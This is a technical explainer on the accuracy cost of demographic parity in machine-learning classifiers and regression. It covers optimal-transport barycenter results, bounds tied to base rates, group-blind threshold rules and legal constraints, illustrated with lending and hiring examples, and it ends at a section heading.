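This is the main theorem of Xian and colleagues for two classes and no tolerance. A barycenter of several distributions is a distribution that minimises the weighted total distance to them. Here it is constrained to put all its mass at 0 and 1. With a tolerance δ, each group gets its own rate q_a, and no two rates may differ by more than δ.

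Subtracting the Bayes risk gives the cost of exact parity:

C(0) = min_q Σ_a p_a W_1(r_a, B_q) − Σ_a p_a min_q W_1(r_a, B_q).

The two terms differ only in whether the lender chooses q once for everyone or separately for each group. In the uniform example, the best common rate is 1/2 by symmetry, and group 1's quantile function is 0.2 + 0.8t. Hence

W_1(r_1, B_½) = ∫₀^½ (0.2 + 0.8t) dt + ∫_½^1 (0.8 − 0.8t) dt = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3,

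and group 0 gives the same value, so C(0) = 0.3 − 0.2875 = 0.0125, as before.

When the scores take finitely many values, the problem is a linear program because the total work and the constraints are linear in the amounts moved. Standard software finds the acceptance rates and the transport plans together.

### More groups

With more than two groups, only the number of terms in the sum changes. But the choice of groups matters, because a lender can satisfy parity for each of two attributes separately and still violate it for their combinations.

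Suppose white men, white women, Black men and Black women each make up a quarter of the applicants. White men and Black women have scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, while white women and Black men have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. The Bayes classifier accepts 62.5% of the people in the first two groups and 37.5% of those in the other two. It therefore accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so requiring parity by sex and by race adds no error. Requiring parity across the four combined groups adds 0.0125 to the error rate.

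Splitting groups further can never lower the cost of exact parity. If a lender accepts white men, Black men, white women and Black women at the same rate, it also accepts men and women at the same rate. Every classifier that satisfies the finer requirement therefore satisfies the coarser one, so the split cannot reduce the lowest risk achievable under parity, and it doesn't change the Bayes risk. This assumes that the classifier could already use both attributes before the split. If the lender also starts using a new attribute for prediction, the scores may change, and the cost can rise or fall.

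Groups defined by two attributes can also differ more than groups defined by either attribute alone. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) uses a dataset of 209,863 records with four groups by gender and race, where the label is whether income is at or above the median. The group figures imply a gap in base rates of about 11 percentage points between men and women and about 5 between Black and non-Black people. The gap between non-Black men and Black women is 15 points.

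### More than two classes

Suppose the lender wants to predict whether an applicant will pay on time, pay late or default. The score s is now a list of three probabilities that add up to 1. It is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one outcome. Predicting class i is wrong with probability 1 − s_i, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between s and the corner for class i. For a score of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and a prediction of the third class, the differences add up to 1, so the chance of error is 0.5.

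Xian and colleagues' theorem holds for any number of classes if this distance replaces |s − y|. Parity then requires that the share of people the lender assigns to any given class be the same in every group.

What no longer works is ranking. Points in a triangle have no natural order from low to high, so the lender can't simply take the top half of each group, and the quantile formula doesn't apply. Instead, the optimal rule adjusts each class probability by an amount that depends on the group, then picks the class with the highest result. Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, derive this rule for two groups. Under exact parity, it assigns a person in group a to the class k with the largest value of

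η_{a,k}(x) − (2a − 1)β_k/p_a,

where η_{a,k}(x) is the true probability of class k and the β_k are constants that equalise the shares. With two classes, this reduces to the threshold rule with t equal to the difference between the two constants. With three, the boundaries between the classes form a Y inside the triangle, and the adjustments move its centre to a different place for each group.

Ties need more care than before. Denis and colleagues assume that the difference between any two class probabilities has a continuous distribution, so exact ties have probability zero. Real models often produce repeated scores, so Denis and colleagues add a little random noise to the estimated probabilities. Xian and colleagues don't need the assumption for their theorem, because a transport plan can split people with identical scores among several classes. They also suggest adding noise in awkward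 cases, and prove that, if the scores are calibrated, the noise raises the error rate by no more than its expected total size across the classes.

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to classifiers that aren't allowed to use the group, and to equal opportunity and equalized odds. Its theorem allows any number of groups and makes no continuity assumption. An optimal classifier picks the class with the highest adjusted score and randomises if several classes tie. For group-aware demographic parity this adds little, since the earlier theorem already covered discrete scores. The new theorem also requires a tolerance above zero and doesn't specify the probabilities to use in a tie.

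To get a formula without ties, Zhang and colleagues add a term to the objective that favors random decisions, equal to their entropy times a weight τ. The solution gives every class some probability, and classes with higher adjusted scores get more. Entropy with k classes is at most log k, so the smoothed classifier's risk exceeds the optimum by at most τ log k. With five classes and τ = 0.01, this bound is 1.6 percentage points.

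### Predicting a number

The theory for classification borrowed its main idea from regression, where the prediction is a number, such as a salary, and the usual measure of error is the squared difference. Demographic parity then requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in every group. Let f(x, a) be the best unconstrained prediction, the expected outcome given x and a. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, prove that parity raises the lowest mean squared error by

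min over ν of Σ_a p_a W_2²(f_a, ν),

where f_a is the distribution of f in group a. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance, W_2², is the work under the cheapest plan when the cost of a move is its squared length. The proof assumes that each f_a has a density. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, reached a similar result independently.

Here the barycenter ν can be any distribution on the line, and it has a simple form. Its quantile function is the weighted average of the groups' quantile functions:

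Q̄(t) = Σ_a p_a Q_a(t).

The best predictor under parity finds a person's rank t within their own group and predicts Q̄(t). Suppose a minority makes up 30% of candidates and has a median predicted salary of 40,000, while the majority's median is 50,000. Under parity, the predicted salary for the median candidate in either group is 0.3 × 40,000 + 0.7 × 50,000 = 47,000.

Parity leaves the average prediction unchanged. Among 100 people at the median, 30 minority candidates gain 7,000 each and the other 70 lose 3,000 each, so the total stays the same. Gains and losses balance in this way at every rank. Chzhen and colleagues also say that the formula shows how much extra money an employer would have to pay. For one candidate from each group, the total does rise from 90,000 to 94,000, but half of that pair is from the minority, compared with 30% of all candidates.

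With two groups, the added squared error equals p_0p_1W_2²(f_0, f_1), where W_2 is a distance between the two groups' score distributions. In the uniform example, the original scores of people at the same rank differ by 0.2 between the groups, so requiring the lender to publish scores that satisfy parity would add 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 to the squared error. In regression, parity adds no error only if the distributions are identical. A yes-or-no decision discards most of the information in the score, so parity can leave its accuracy unchanged even when the distributions differ.

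Regression also has a simple compromise between accuracy and parity. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, restate a result by Chzhen and Schreuder, who measure a predictor's unfairness by the barycenter formula above. If the employer may keep a share ε of the unconstrained predictor's unfairness, the best predictor is

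f_ε = (1 − √ε) f_DP + √ε f,

where f_DP is the best predictor under exact parity. With ε = 1/4, everyone's prediction moves halfway. This halves the gap between people of equal rank, and it adds only a quarter of the squared error that full parity would add.

### From regression back to classification

A lender that already has the regression solution can get the best classifier under exact parity by accepting everyone whose parity-adjusted score, f_DP(x, a), is at least 1/2. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023) show this in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, assuming that each group's score distribution is continuous and covers an interval.

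The quantile formula explains why. At a common acceptance rate q, the error rate in group a is

∫₀^{1−q} Q_a(t) dt + ∫_{1−q}^1 (1 − Q_a(t)) dt.

This expression is linear in Q_a, so its weighted average over the groups is the same expression with Q̄ in place of Q_a. The overall risk under parity is therefore the risk in a single population whose scores have the barycenter's distribution. The best q is the one given by that population's Bayes classifier, which thresholds scores at 1/2.

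A Bayes risk always equals 1/2 − E|η − 1/2|, and applying this to both populations gives the exact cost that Gaucher and colleagues report:

C(0) = E|η − 1/2| − E|f_DP − 1/2|.

In the uniform example, the adjusted scores are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, and the cost is 0.2125 − 0.2 = 0.0125. Averaging the groups' scores at each rank moves some of them closer to 1/2, where decisions are less certain. If all groups are on the same side of 1/2 at a given rank, their average distance from 1/2 doesn't change, so that rank adds nothing to the cost. In this example, only the middle quarter of the ranks contributes.

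Because the adjusted score has the same distribution in every group, the lender can later change the threshold, for example from 0.5 to 0.6 if defaults become more expensive, and still satisfy parity. Gaucher and colleagues prove that a single threshold on this score is also optimal for other performance measures, including the F-score, which balances missed positives against false positives.

The shortcut doesn't work for partial parity. If the lender applies a threshold of 1/2 to the compromise predictor f_ε, the implied thresholds on the original scores generally don't average 1/2 across the population, so another classifier with the same disparity makes fewer errors.

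### Upper bounds on the price

Before these exact formulas, *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) bounded the cost by comparing the groups' features instead of their scores. Later papers usually cite it as Gordaliza et al., after Paula Gordaliza, the first author of the 2019 conference version. In the paper's setup, a lender "repairs" its data by moving each applicant's features x to new values T_a(x) so that both groups have the same feature distribution. Any classifier that uses only the repaired features then satisfies parity.

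Their theorem assumes that the score is Lipschitz in the features, meaning that it changes by at most K for each unit of distance. Let μ_a be the distribution of features in group a and ν the common distribution after repair. If each group moves by the cheapest plan, the lowest risk on the repaired data exceeds the Bayes risk by at most

2√2 K [Σ_a p_a W_2²(μ_a, ν)]^½.

The bound is smallest when ν is the barycenter of the groups' features. This result gave some justification for a repair method that others had already proposed, but the paper cautions that this is "only an upper bound".

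The theorem also needs a condition that the paper omits. Suppose the features have the same distribution in both groups, but everyone in group 1 repays and everyone in group 0 defaults. The features need no repair, so the bound is zero. But the features don't help predict who will repay, so the best classifier that uses them alone is wrong about everyone in the smaller group. The bound holds if the score is the same function of the features in both groups.

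Even then, the bound is very loose. If the score itself is the only feature in the uniform example, then K = 1. Each group has to move by 0.1, and the bound is 0.28, about 23 times the true loss in accuracy of 0.0125. Steeper scores make the bound looser. A lender can always satisfy parity by accepting everyone or nobody, and the better of these is wrong at most half the time, so a bound above 0.5 is uninformative. If the score climbs from 0 to 1 over a tenth of a unit, K is at least 10, and a typical move of 0.02 puts the bound above 0.5.

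Partial repair, such as moving everyone's features 80% of the way to the barycenter, can also leave the groups perfectly distinguishable if they started far enough apart. del Barrio and colleagues therefore propose a random repair, which moves each person's features all the way with probability λ and otherwise leaves them unchanged. This caps the disparity of any classifier at 1 − λ. But a given classifier's risk then changes linearly with λ, whereas the parity-optimal classifier adds less error by changing the borderline decisions first.

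Gaucher and colleagues obtain a better bound by working with scores. Their exact formula implies that

C(0) ≤ E|η − f_DP| ≤ √U,

where U is the squared error that parity would add in regression. This needs no Lipschitz condition and covers any number of groups. When the score is the same function of the features in every group, it is smaller than the feature-based bound by a factor of at least 2√2. In the uniform example it gives 0.1, still eight times the true cost, because it counts the gap between the groups at every rank and not only at the ranks where they fall on opposite sides of 1/2.

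However, no bound of this form can have a smaller constant, because √U and the cost are both 0.5 when two groups are of equal size and every score is 1 in one group and 0 in the other.

*Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) still described finding a lower bound on the accuracy lost to exact parity in classification as an unsolved problem. The barycenter theorem gives the exact loss, so a lender that knows its score distributions no longer needs a bound.

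## What makes the cost large or small

The cost of parity depends on the groups' score distributions, not only on the gap between their base rates. Few lenders know their true score distributions, but any lender with past records can calculate the base rates by counting how many people in each group repaid. Some papers come close to assuming that the gap in base rates determines the cost. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) write that parity "will cripple the utility" if group membership and the label are correlated. With two groups and a yes-or-no label, this means that the base rates differ. They base this claim on a theorem that Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

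### A lower bound on total error

Let b_a be the base rate in group a and e_a the error rate of some classifier in that group. The theorem states that, if the classifier satisfies exact parity,

e_0 + e_1 ≥ |b_1 − b_0|.

The proof starts with a single group. If 60 people out of 100 would repay and the lender accepts 50, it must have rejected at least ten people who would have repaid. So the acceptance rate q_a can't differ from the base rate by more than the error rate:

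|b_a − q_a| = |E[Y − Ŷ | A = a]| ≤ E[|Y − Ŷ| | A = a] = e_a.

Under parity, both groups have the same acceptance rate q. The distance between the two base rates is at most the distance from one to q plus the distance from q to the other, which gives

|b_1 − b_0| ≤ |b_1 − q| + |q − b_0| ≤ e_1 + e_0.

The theorem applies to any classifier that satisfies demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon had a particular method in mind, in which a neural network learns to describe applicants in a way that hides their group, but the proof doesn't depend on it. The theorem also implies that at least one group has an error rate of at least half the gap |b_1 − b_0|. If the classifier has a disparity of δ instead of zero, the same proof gives a bound of |b_1 − b_0| − δ.

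However, the theorem gives a lower bound on total error, and most classifiers have at least that much error without any fairness constraint. In the uniform example, the base rates are 60% and 40%, so the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.20 under parity. The Bayes classifier, which ignores parity, has an error rate of 0.2875 in each group. These sum to 0.575, nearly three times the bound, and parity raises the sum only to 0.60. A lender that knew only the base rates and the theorem could not tell whether parity would add any error.

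### Noiseless labels

The bound becomes exact when the features fully determine the label, so that every score is 0 or 1. The Bayes classifier then makes no mistakes, and every error under parity is an added error. Since the overall risk weights each group's error rate by its size,

R = p_0e_0 + p_1e_1 ≥ min(p_0, p_1) · (e_0 + e_1) ≥ min(p_0, p_1) · |b_1 − b_0|.

The lender can reach this minimum. It decides correctly about everyone in the larger group, then accepts the smaller group at the same rate, which makes it wrong about a share of the smaller group equal to the gap. Hence, for noiseless labels,

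C(0) = min(p_0, p_1) · |b_1 − b_0|.

Menon and Williamson's example with all-or-nothing scores fits this result. With their cut-off at 0.5, group 1 is a quarter of the population and has a base rate of 1, while the rest of the population has a base rate of 1/3. The formula gives 1/4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.17, which matches the earlier value. With a tolerance of δ, the gap in the formula shrinks to |b_1 − b_0| − δ.

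With more than two groups, the lender must pick the single acceptance rate q that minimises Σ_a p_a|b_a − q|. In the journal version of their paper, Zhao and Gordon (2022) compute the corresponding bound with a linear program. For a yes-or-no label, the best q is a weighted median of the base rates. If three groups of equal size have base rates of 20%, 30% and 70%, the lender should accept 30% of each, and parity adds (0.10 + 0 + 0.40)/3 ≈ 0.17 to the risk.

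### How noise changes the result

If the labels in the uniform example were noiseless but the base rates were still 60% and 40%, parity would add 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 to the risk. With the uniform scores, it adds 0.0125, an eighth as much.

The Bayes classifier's disparity is 0.25 with the uniform scores and 0.20 with noiseless labels, so among 1,000 applicants the lender has to reverse 125 decisions in the first case and 100 in the second. Accuracy still falls less with the uniform scores, because the 125 people have scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and reversing a decision about one of them adds only 0.1 expected errors on average. With noiseless labels, each reversal adds one error.

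Some kinds of noise preserve the link between the cost of parity and base rates, though. Suppose a clerk records the wrong outcome for a randomly chosen fraction ρ < 1/2 of applicants. A classifier with risk R on the true labels then has risk R(1 − ρ) + (1 − R)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R on the recorded ones. The difference in risk between any two classifiers is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, and so is the cost of parity. The gap in base rates is multiplied by the same factor. So if the labels were noiseless before the clerk's errors, the cost is still the smaller group's share times the gap in recorded base rates.

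In that case all applicants are equally hard to predict. The formula fails when some applicants are much harder to predict than others, because the lender can then satisfy parity by reversing the decisions it is least sure about.

The proof of Zhao and Gordon's theorem also shows how far off the formula can be. For any score distributions,

|C(0) − min(p_0, p_1) · |b_1 − b_0|| ≤ R*.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the cost. The risk under parity is at least min(p_0, p_1) · |b_1 − b_0|, and the cost is that risk minus R*, so the cost is at least min(p_0, p_1) · |b_1 − b_0| − R*. For an upper bound, the lender can reverse the Bayes classifier's decisions for a share |D| of the smaller group. Each reversal adds at most one error, so the cost is at most min(p_0, p_1) · |D|. The Bayes classifier's acceptance rate in each group differs from that group's base rate by at most its error rate there,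 so |D| exceeds the base-rate gap by at most the sum of the two error rates. That sum times the smaller group's share is at most R*, so the cost is at most min(p_0, p_1) · |b_1 − b_0| + R*.

If the best possible classifier is wrong 1% of the time, the base rates determine the accuracy cost to within one percentage point. For a lender with the uniform scores, this minimum error rate (the Bayes risk) is almost 29%, and the bound allows any cost from zero to almost 39%.

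### Equal base rates with a cost, and unequal ones without

When labels are noisy, the gap in base rates is not enough to determine whether demographic parity reduces accuracy. Two small examples, both with groups of equal size, show this.

In the first, five sixths of group 1 have a score of 0.6 and the rest have a score of 0. In group 0, five sixths have a score of 0.4 and the rest have a score of 1. Both base rates are 50%, but the Bayes classifier accepts everyone with a score of 0.6 and nobody with a score of 0.4, so it accepts 83% of group 1 and 17% of group 0. To close this gap of two thirds, the lender has to reverse decisions for people whose scores are 0.1 away from 1/2, and each reversal adds 0.2 expected errors. Exact parity therefore adds 0.5 × 2/3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.067 to the risk, raising it from 33% to 40%.

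In the second example, half of group 1 have a score of 0.9 and half have 0.1, while half of group 0 have a score of 0.6 and half have 0.1. The base rates are 50% and 35%, so group and label are correlated. The Bayes classifier still accepts half of each group, so it already satisfies demographic parity, and requiring parity does not reduce accuracy.

Xian and colleagues, whose barycenter theorem extends the noiseless result to noisy labels, construct similar cases in Examples A.4 and A.5 of their paper.

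The reason for the mismatch is that base rates and decisions depend on different parts of the score distribution. Recall that S_a(θ) is the share of group a with a score above θ. A group's average score equals the area under this curve, so

b_1 − b_0 = ∫ [S_1(θ) − S_0(θ)] dθ, with θ running from 0 to 1.

The integrand is the disparity the lender would have with a common threshold of θ. The base-rate gap is therefore the average disparity over all thresholds, whereas D is the disparity at 1/2 alone. In the first example, the disparity is 2/3 for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 and −1/6 everywhere else, so the average is zero. In the second, the disparity is zero for thresholds up to 0.6 and 1/2 for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9.

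A lender's optimal classifier can therefore stop satisfying demographic parity when the lender changes how heavily it weighs each kind of mistake. If defaults become expensive enough that the lender in the second example raises its threshold to 0.7, it will accept half of group 1 and nobody from group 0, even though no applicant's chance of repaying has changed.

The table compares the noiseless formula with the actual cost in several examples with equal-sized groups. The last row is Menon and Williamson's smooth example, with the cut-off at 0.

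| Scores | Base-rate gap | Bayes disparity | Cost predicted from base rates | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 or 1, base rates 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.0125 |
| 0.9 or 0.3 in both groups | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 or 0 against 0.4 or 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 against 0.6 or 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Smooth, between 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

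The Bayes disparity doesn't predict the cost well on its own either. It is largest in the last row, where the Bayes classifier accepts all of one group and none of the other, but the scores in that row are all close to 1/2, so changing a decision loses little accuracy.

### Group size

Now let the group sizes vary in the uniform example while the scores within each group stay the same. The densities near 1/2 are constant, so the approximation for small disparities is exact and gives

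C(0) = 0.25²/(1.25/p_0 + 1.25/p_1) = 0.05 · p_0p_1.

The accuracy loss is 0.0125 when the groups are equal in size, 0.0045 when group 0 is a tenth of the population, and about 0.0005 when it is a hundredth.

The cost falls because the lender barely has to change the large group's acceptance rate. When group 0 is a tenth of applicants, the lender accepts 60% of each group by using thresholds of 0.52 for group 1 and 0.32 for group 0. Without the parity constraint, it would accept 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0. Group 0's rate changes much more, but that group counts for only a tenth of overall accuracy. Zhao and Gordon similarly note that overall error can be small even if the minority's error rate is large.

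The cost disappears as either group becomes very small, whatever the scores, because C(0) ≤ min(p_0, p_1) · |D|. For a fixed common acceptance rate, the added risk is an average of the errors added in the two groups, weighted by group size, so it changes linearly as p_0 rises from 0 to 1. Each acceptance rate gives one such line, and the cost of parity is the lowest of them at each value of p_0. The cost is therefore a concave function of p_0 that is zero at both ends, but its peak can be anywhere in between, not necessarily where the groups are equal in size.

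In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, closing the gap by accepting more people from group 0 adds 0.12 errors per member of that group, and closing it by rejecting people from group 1 adds 0.24 per member of group 1. The lender chooses whichever adds fewer errors overall, so the accuracy cost is the smaller of 0.12p_0 and 0.24p_1. It is 0.06 when the groups are equal in size and peaks at 0.08 when group 0 makes up two thirds of the population.

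These effects make accuracy losses harder to compare across datasets. Two lenders could have the same score distribution for each group and still report losses that differ by a factor of nearly three, because one has a 10% minority and the other has groups of equal size.

### Why better features can raise or lower the cost

A lender that buys new data on its applicants can tell apart people who used to have the same score, so some of their scores rise and others fall. If the lender already uses group membership, each group's average score stays the same, because the group's base rate hasn't changed. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2018) proves a closely related result for lenders that keep the same data but switch to a more flexible statistical method. The new predictions equal the old ones plus a term that averages zero and is uncorrelated with them, so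 better prediction spreads scores out around an unchanged mean.

Extra features never raise the Bayes risk or the lowest risk under parity, because the lender can ignore them. The cost of parity is the difference between these two risks, so it grows if the Bayes risk falls more and shrinks if the risk under parity falls more.

The uniform example shows both directions. In the table, the base rates are 60% and 40% throughout, and the groups are of equal size.

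| What the lender knows | Bayes risk | Lowest risk under parity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership only | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Features that give the uniform scores | 0.2875 | 0.30 | 0.0125 |
| Features that determine the label | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the first row, everyone in group 1 scores 0.6 and everyone in group 0 scores 0.4. Without parity, the lender accepts all of group 1 and rejects all of group 0. Parity prevents it from using group membership, which is the only information it has. Moderately good features let the lender find strong applicants in both groups and leave some borderline cases. With perfect features, as in the first row, there are no borderline cases.

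Better features can also raise the accuracy cost of parity. If the base rates are 40% and 20%, a lender that knows only each applicant's group rejects everyone, which satisfies parity at no cost. With perfect features, the cost would be 0.10. Parity often has no accuracy cost for a poor model, because a model that can't identify anyone worth accepting rejects everyone in both groups.

New data on one group can fail to improve accuracy under parity. In the earlier example, half of group 1 have a score of 0.9, half of group 0 have a score of 0.6 and everyone else has a score of 0.1. Now the lender obtains rent records that split the people with a score of 0.6 into equal halves, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Without a fairness constraint, it would reject the people with a score of 0.3, which lowers the Bayes risk from 17.5% to 12.5%. But it would then accept only a quarter of group 0, compared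 with half of group 1. The best way to restore parity is to accept the people with a score of 0.3, which leaves the decisions and the risk of 17.5% the same as before the lender had the records. The cost of parity rises from zero to five percentage points because only the unconstrained risk has fallen.

A rising cost is therefore not a reason to avoid collecting data. In the table, a lender that moves from the first row to the second and adopts parity at the same time cuts its risk from 0.40 to 0.30. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2025), in *One threshold doesn't fit all*, find a similar pattern in credit bureau data when they use machine learning and set separate thresholds for lower-income neighbourhoods. According to the working-paper version, the separate thresholds cost lenders less than they gain from machine learning. These thresholds equalise access among creditworthy borrowers,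 which is closer to equal opportunity than to demographic parity. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, notes that researchers have improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data, though fairness there usually means similar error rates across groups. These results show that accuracy and fairness can improve together, but not that the cost as defined here fell.

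Fuster and colleagues compared logistic regression with a random forest, a machine learning method that averages many decision trees, using records of nearly ten million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. In their model of the credit market, the random forest slightly reduced the differences in acceptance rates between racial and ethnic groups but widened the differences in interest rates. When the gap in acceptance rates is smaller, fewer decisions have to change to reach parity, but whether the accuracy cost is also lower depends on how confident the random forest is about the applicants affected.

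The cost also depends on the fairness criterion. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) attribute the trade-off under equal opportunity to noisier features in the disadvantaged group, which make its positive and negative labels harder to separate. They derive a condition under which more features improve that separation. But unequal separation does not necessarily affect the cost of demographic parity.

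Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, and the lender sees one feature, which is normally distributed with a variance of 1 for each outcome in each group. In group 0, its mean is 4 for people who would repay and 1 for people who would default, as in one of Dutta and colleagues' illustrations. In group 1, let the means be 4 and 0. The Bayes classifier puts each group's cut-off halfway between its two means and accepts exactly half of each group, so requiring demographic parity does not reduce accuracy. But it accepts about 93% of the people who would repay in group 0 and 98% in group 1, so requiring equal opportunity would reduce accuracy. Better data on group 0 could close the gap between these two rates, and the accuracy cost of demographic parity would still be zero.

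### The drivers and their directions

Each row describes the effect of one change on C(0) when the other conditions stay the same as far as possible.

| Change | Effect on the cost of exact parity |
|---|---|
| Larger disparity of the Bayes classifier | Raises it. For small disparities and continuous scores, doubling the disparity roughly quadruples the cost. |
| More people with scores near 1/2 | Lowers it. |
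| One group becomes very small | Lowers it towards zero. The peak need not be at equal sizes. |
| Random label errors at rate ρ for everyone | Multiply it by 1 − 2ρ. |
| Noise that differs between applicants | Lowers it if it makes the reversed decisions less certain, but can raise it by creating disparity at 1/2. |
| Wider gap in base rates | Raises it in proportion if labels are noiseless. Otherwise the direction depends on the scores. |
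| Better features | Either direction, although the lowest risk under parity never rises. |

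## When the classifier may not use group membership

A lender has to know each applicant's group to apply separate thresholds. Often it doesn't know, or the law forbids it to use that information. It then needs a group-blind classifier, which uses only the features x. Under parity, the best group-blind classifier can't have a lower risk than the best group-aware one, because a group-aware classifier can use group membership but doesn't have to.

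### Legal and practical limits

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes two kinds of discrimination under Title VII, the employment part of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, which includes basing decisions explicitly on a protected characteristic and using a proxy for one, such as a literacy test for voters. Disparate impact comes from a practice that looks neutral but harms a protected group without justification.

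An employer that sets a separate threshold for each group reduces disparate impact but risks disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating on similar grounds, and its regulations generally stop them from asking about race outside mortgage lending.

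In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. This weakened the federal pressure towards equal acceptance rates but did not lift the ban on disparate treatment. The order does not bind courts, and a lender's or employer's legal position also depends on its sector and state.

In the European Union, the main obstacle is data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion or health, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The prohibition does not cover sex or age. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process the restricted data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This may help a lender train a group-blind classifier, but it does not in itself authorise separate thresholds for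 each group.

Privacy protection can also make group membership unavailable when the model is in use. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, call separate group thresholds impractical in that case. Their method, like the theory below, still needs group labels during development. Zeng and colleagues note that the problem is very different when those labels are also missing.

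### The group-blind rule

A group-blind lender works with two probabilities. One is the score given the features alone, η(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). The other is q(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x), the probability that someone with these features belongs to group 1. The risk has the same form as before, with η(x) in place of η_a(x). The disparity changes, because the lender no longer knows whose acceptance rate a decision will raise. Of the people with features x, a share q(x) belongs to group 1 and the rest to group 0, so accepting them affects the disparity in proportion to

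w(x) = q(x)/p_1 − (1 − q(x))/p_0 = (q(x) − p_1)/(p_0p_1).

Both the risk and the disparity are still linear in f, so the earlier argument with a price t on disparity carries over without change. The best rule is

accept if η(x) > 1/2 + t(q(x) − p_1)/(2p_0p_1).

The threshold now depends on a person's features. If the Bayes classifier favours group 1, t is positive, and people whose features make them more likely than average to belong to group 1 face a higher threshold. The average threshold is still 1/2, because the average of q(x) over the population is p_1. If the features determine the group, q(x) is always 0 or 1 and the formula gives the two group-aware thresholds.

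Menon and Williamson derive this rule in their Proposition 3, again leaving the user to tune the parameter. Zeng and colleagues specify t for a given tolerance in their Corollary 4.11, assuming continuous distributions.

Chen and colleagues express the same rule as a list of decisions to reverse. They give each decision a "bias score", which is the disparity that reversing it removes divided by the error it adds. They then reverse the decisions with the highest scores until the disparity is within the tolerance. A lender can therefore start from an existing model, add a second model that estimates q(x), and search for a single cut-off for the bias score.

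### Parity by hair length

In this invented example, an employer chooses among equal numbers of men (group 1) and women (group 0). High-skill people have a score of 0.8 and low-skill people a score of 0.4, regardless of sex. High-skill people make up 75% of the men and 25% of the women. The Bayes classifier accepts exactly the high-skill people, so its disparity is 0.50 and its risk is 30%.

If the employer may use sex, it reaches parity with the smallest loss of accuracy by accepting two thirds of the low-skill women. This closes the 50-point gap and adds 0.2 expected errors per additional woman accepted, so accuracy falls by 0.5 × 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.05.

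Now suppose the employer can't use sex but can see hair length, which has nothing to do with skill among people of the same sex. If 90% of women and 10% of men have long hair, the employer should accept low-skill people with long hair, nearly all of whom are women. This group contains 67.5% of women and 2.5% of men, so accepting everyone in it would close 65 points of the gap. The employer needs to close only 50, so it accepts 10/13 of the group, or about 77%. The group makes up 35% of applicants, so accuracy falls by 0.35 × 10/13 × 0.2 ≈ 0.054.

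Hair length is a weaker signal of sex if 70% of women and 30% of men have long hair. Accepting every low-skill person with long hair then closes 45 points of the gap and adds 0.06 to the risk. The employer could close the last five points by accepting low-skill people with short hair, but the sexes are so evenly mixed among them that it would have to accept them all, which would add 0.04. Rejecting a ninth of the high-skill people with short hair instead adds only 0.02, for a total increase of 0.08.

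| Skill and hair | Score | Threshold and decision (90% and 10% long) | Threshold and decision (70% and 30% long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, long | 0.8 | 0.45, accept | 0.55, accept |
| High, short | 0.8 | 0.60, accept | 0.80, accept 8/9 |
| Low, long | 0.4 | 0.40, accept 10/13 | 0.20, accept |
| Low, short | 0.4 | 0.55, reject | 0.45, reject |

The thresholds differ between people with the same hair length because skill also carries information about sex. Among applicants with long hair, those with high skill are more likely than those with low skill to be men.

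Among 1,000 applicants in the first case, the employer accepts about 260 low-skill women and 10 low-skill men because they have long hair, but rejects about 38 equally low-skill women because theirs is short. In the second case, the employer accepts all 300 low-skill people with long hair, including about 38 men, and rejects about 33 high-skill people with short hair. Those 33 include four women, whom the Bayes classifier would have accepted, so a constraint meant to raise women's acceptance rate has led to their rejection.

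If hair length carried no information about sex, the employer could reach parity only by treating high-skill and low-skill people alike. Its best choice would be to accept everyone, which would lower accuracy by 0.10. The accuracy loss from group-blind parity in this example therefore ranges from 0.05, when hair length predicts sex perfectly, to 0.10, when it doesn't help predict sex at all.

### The same side effect in trained models

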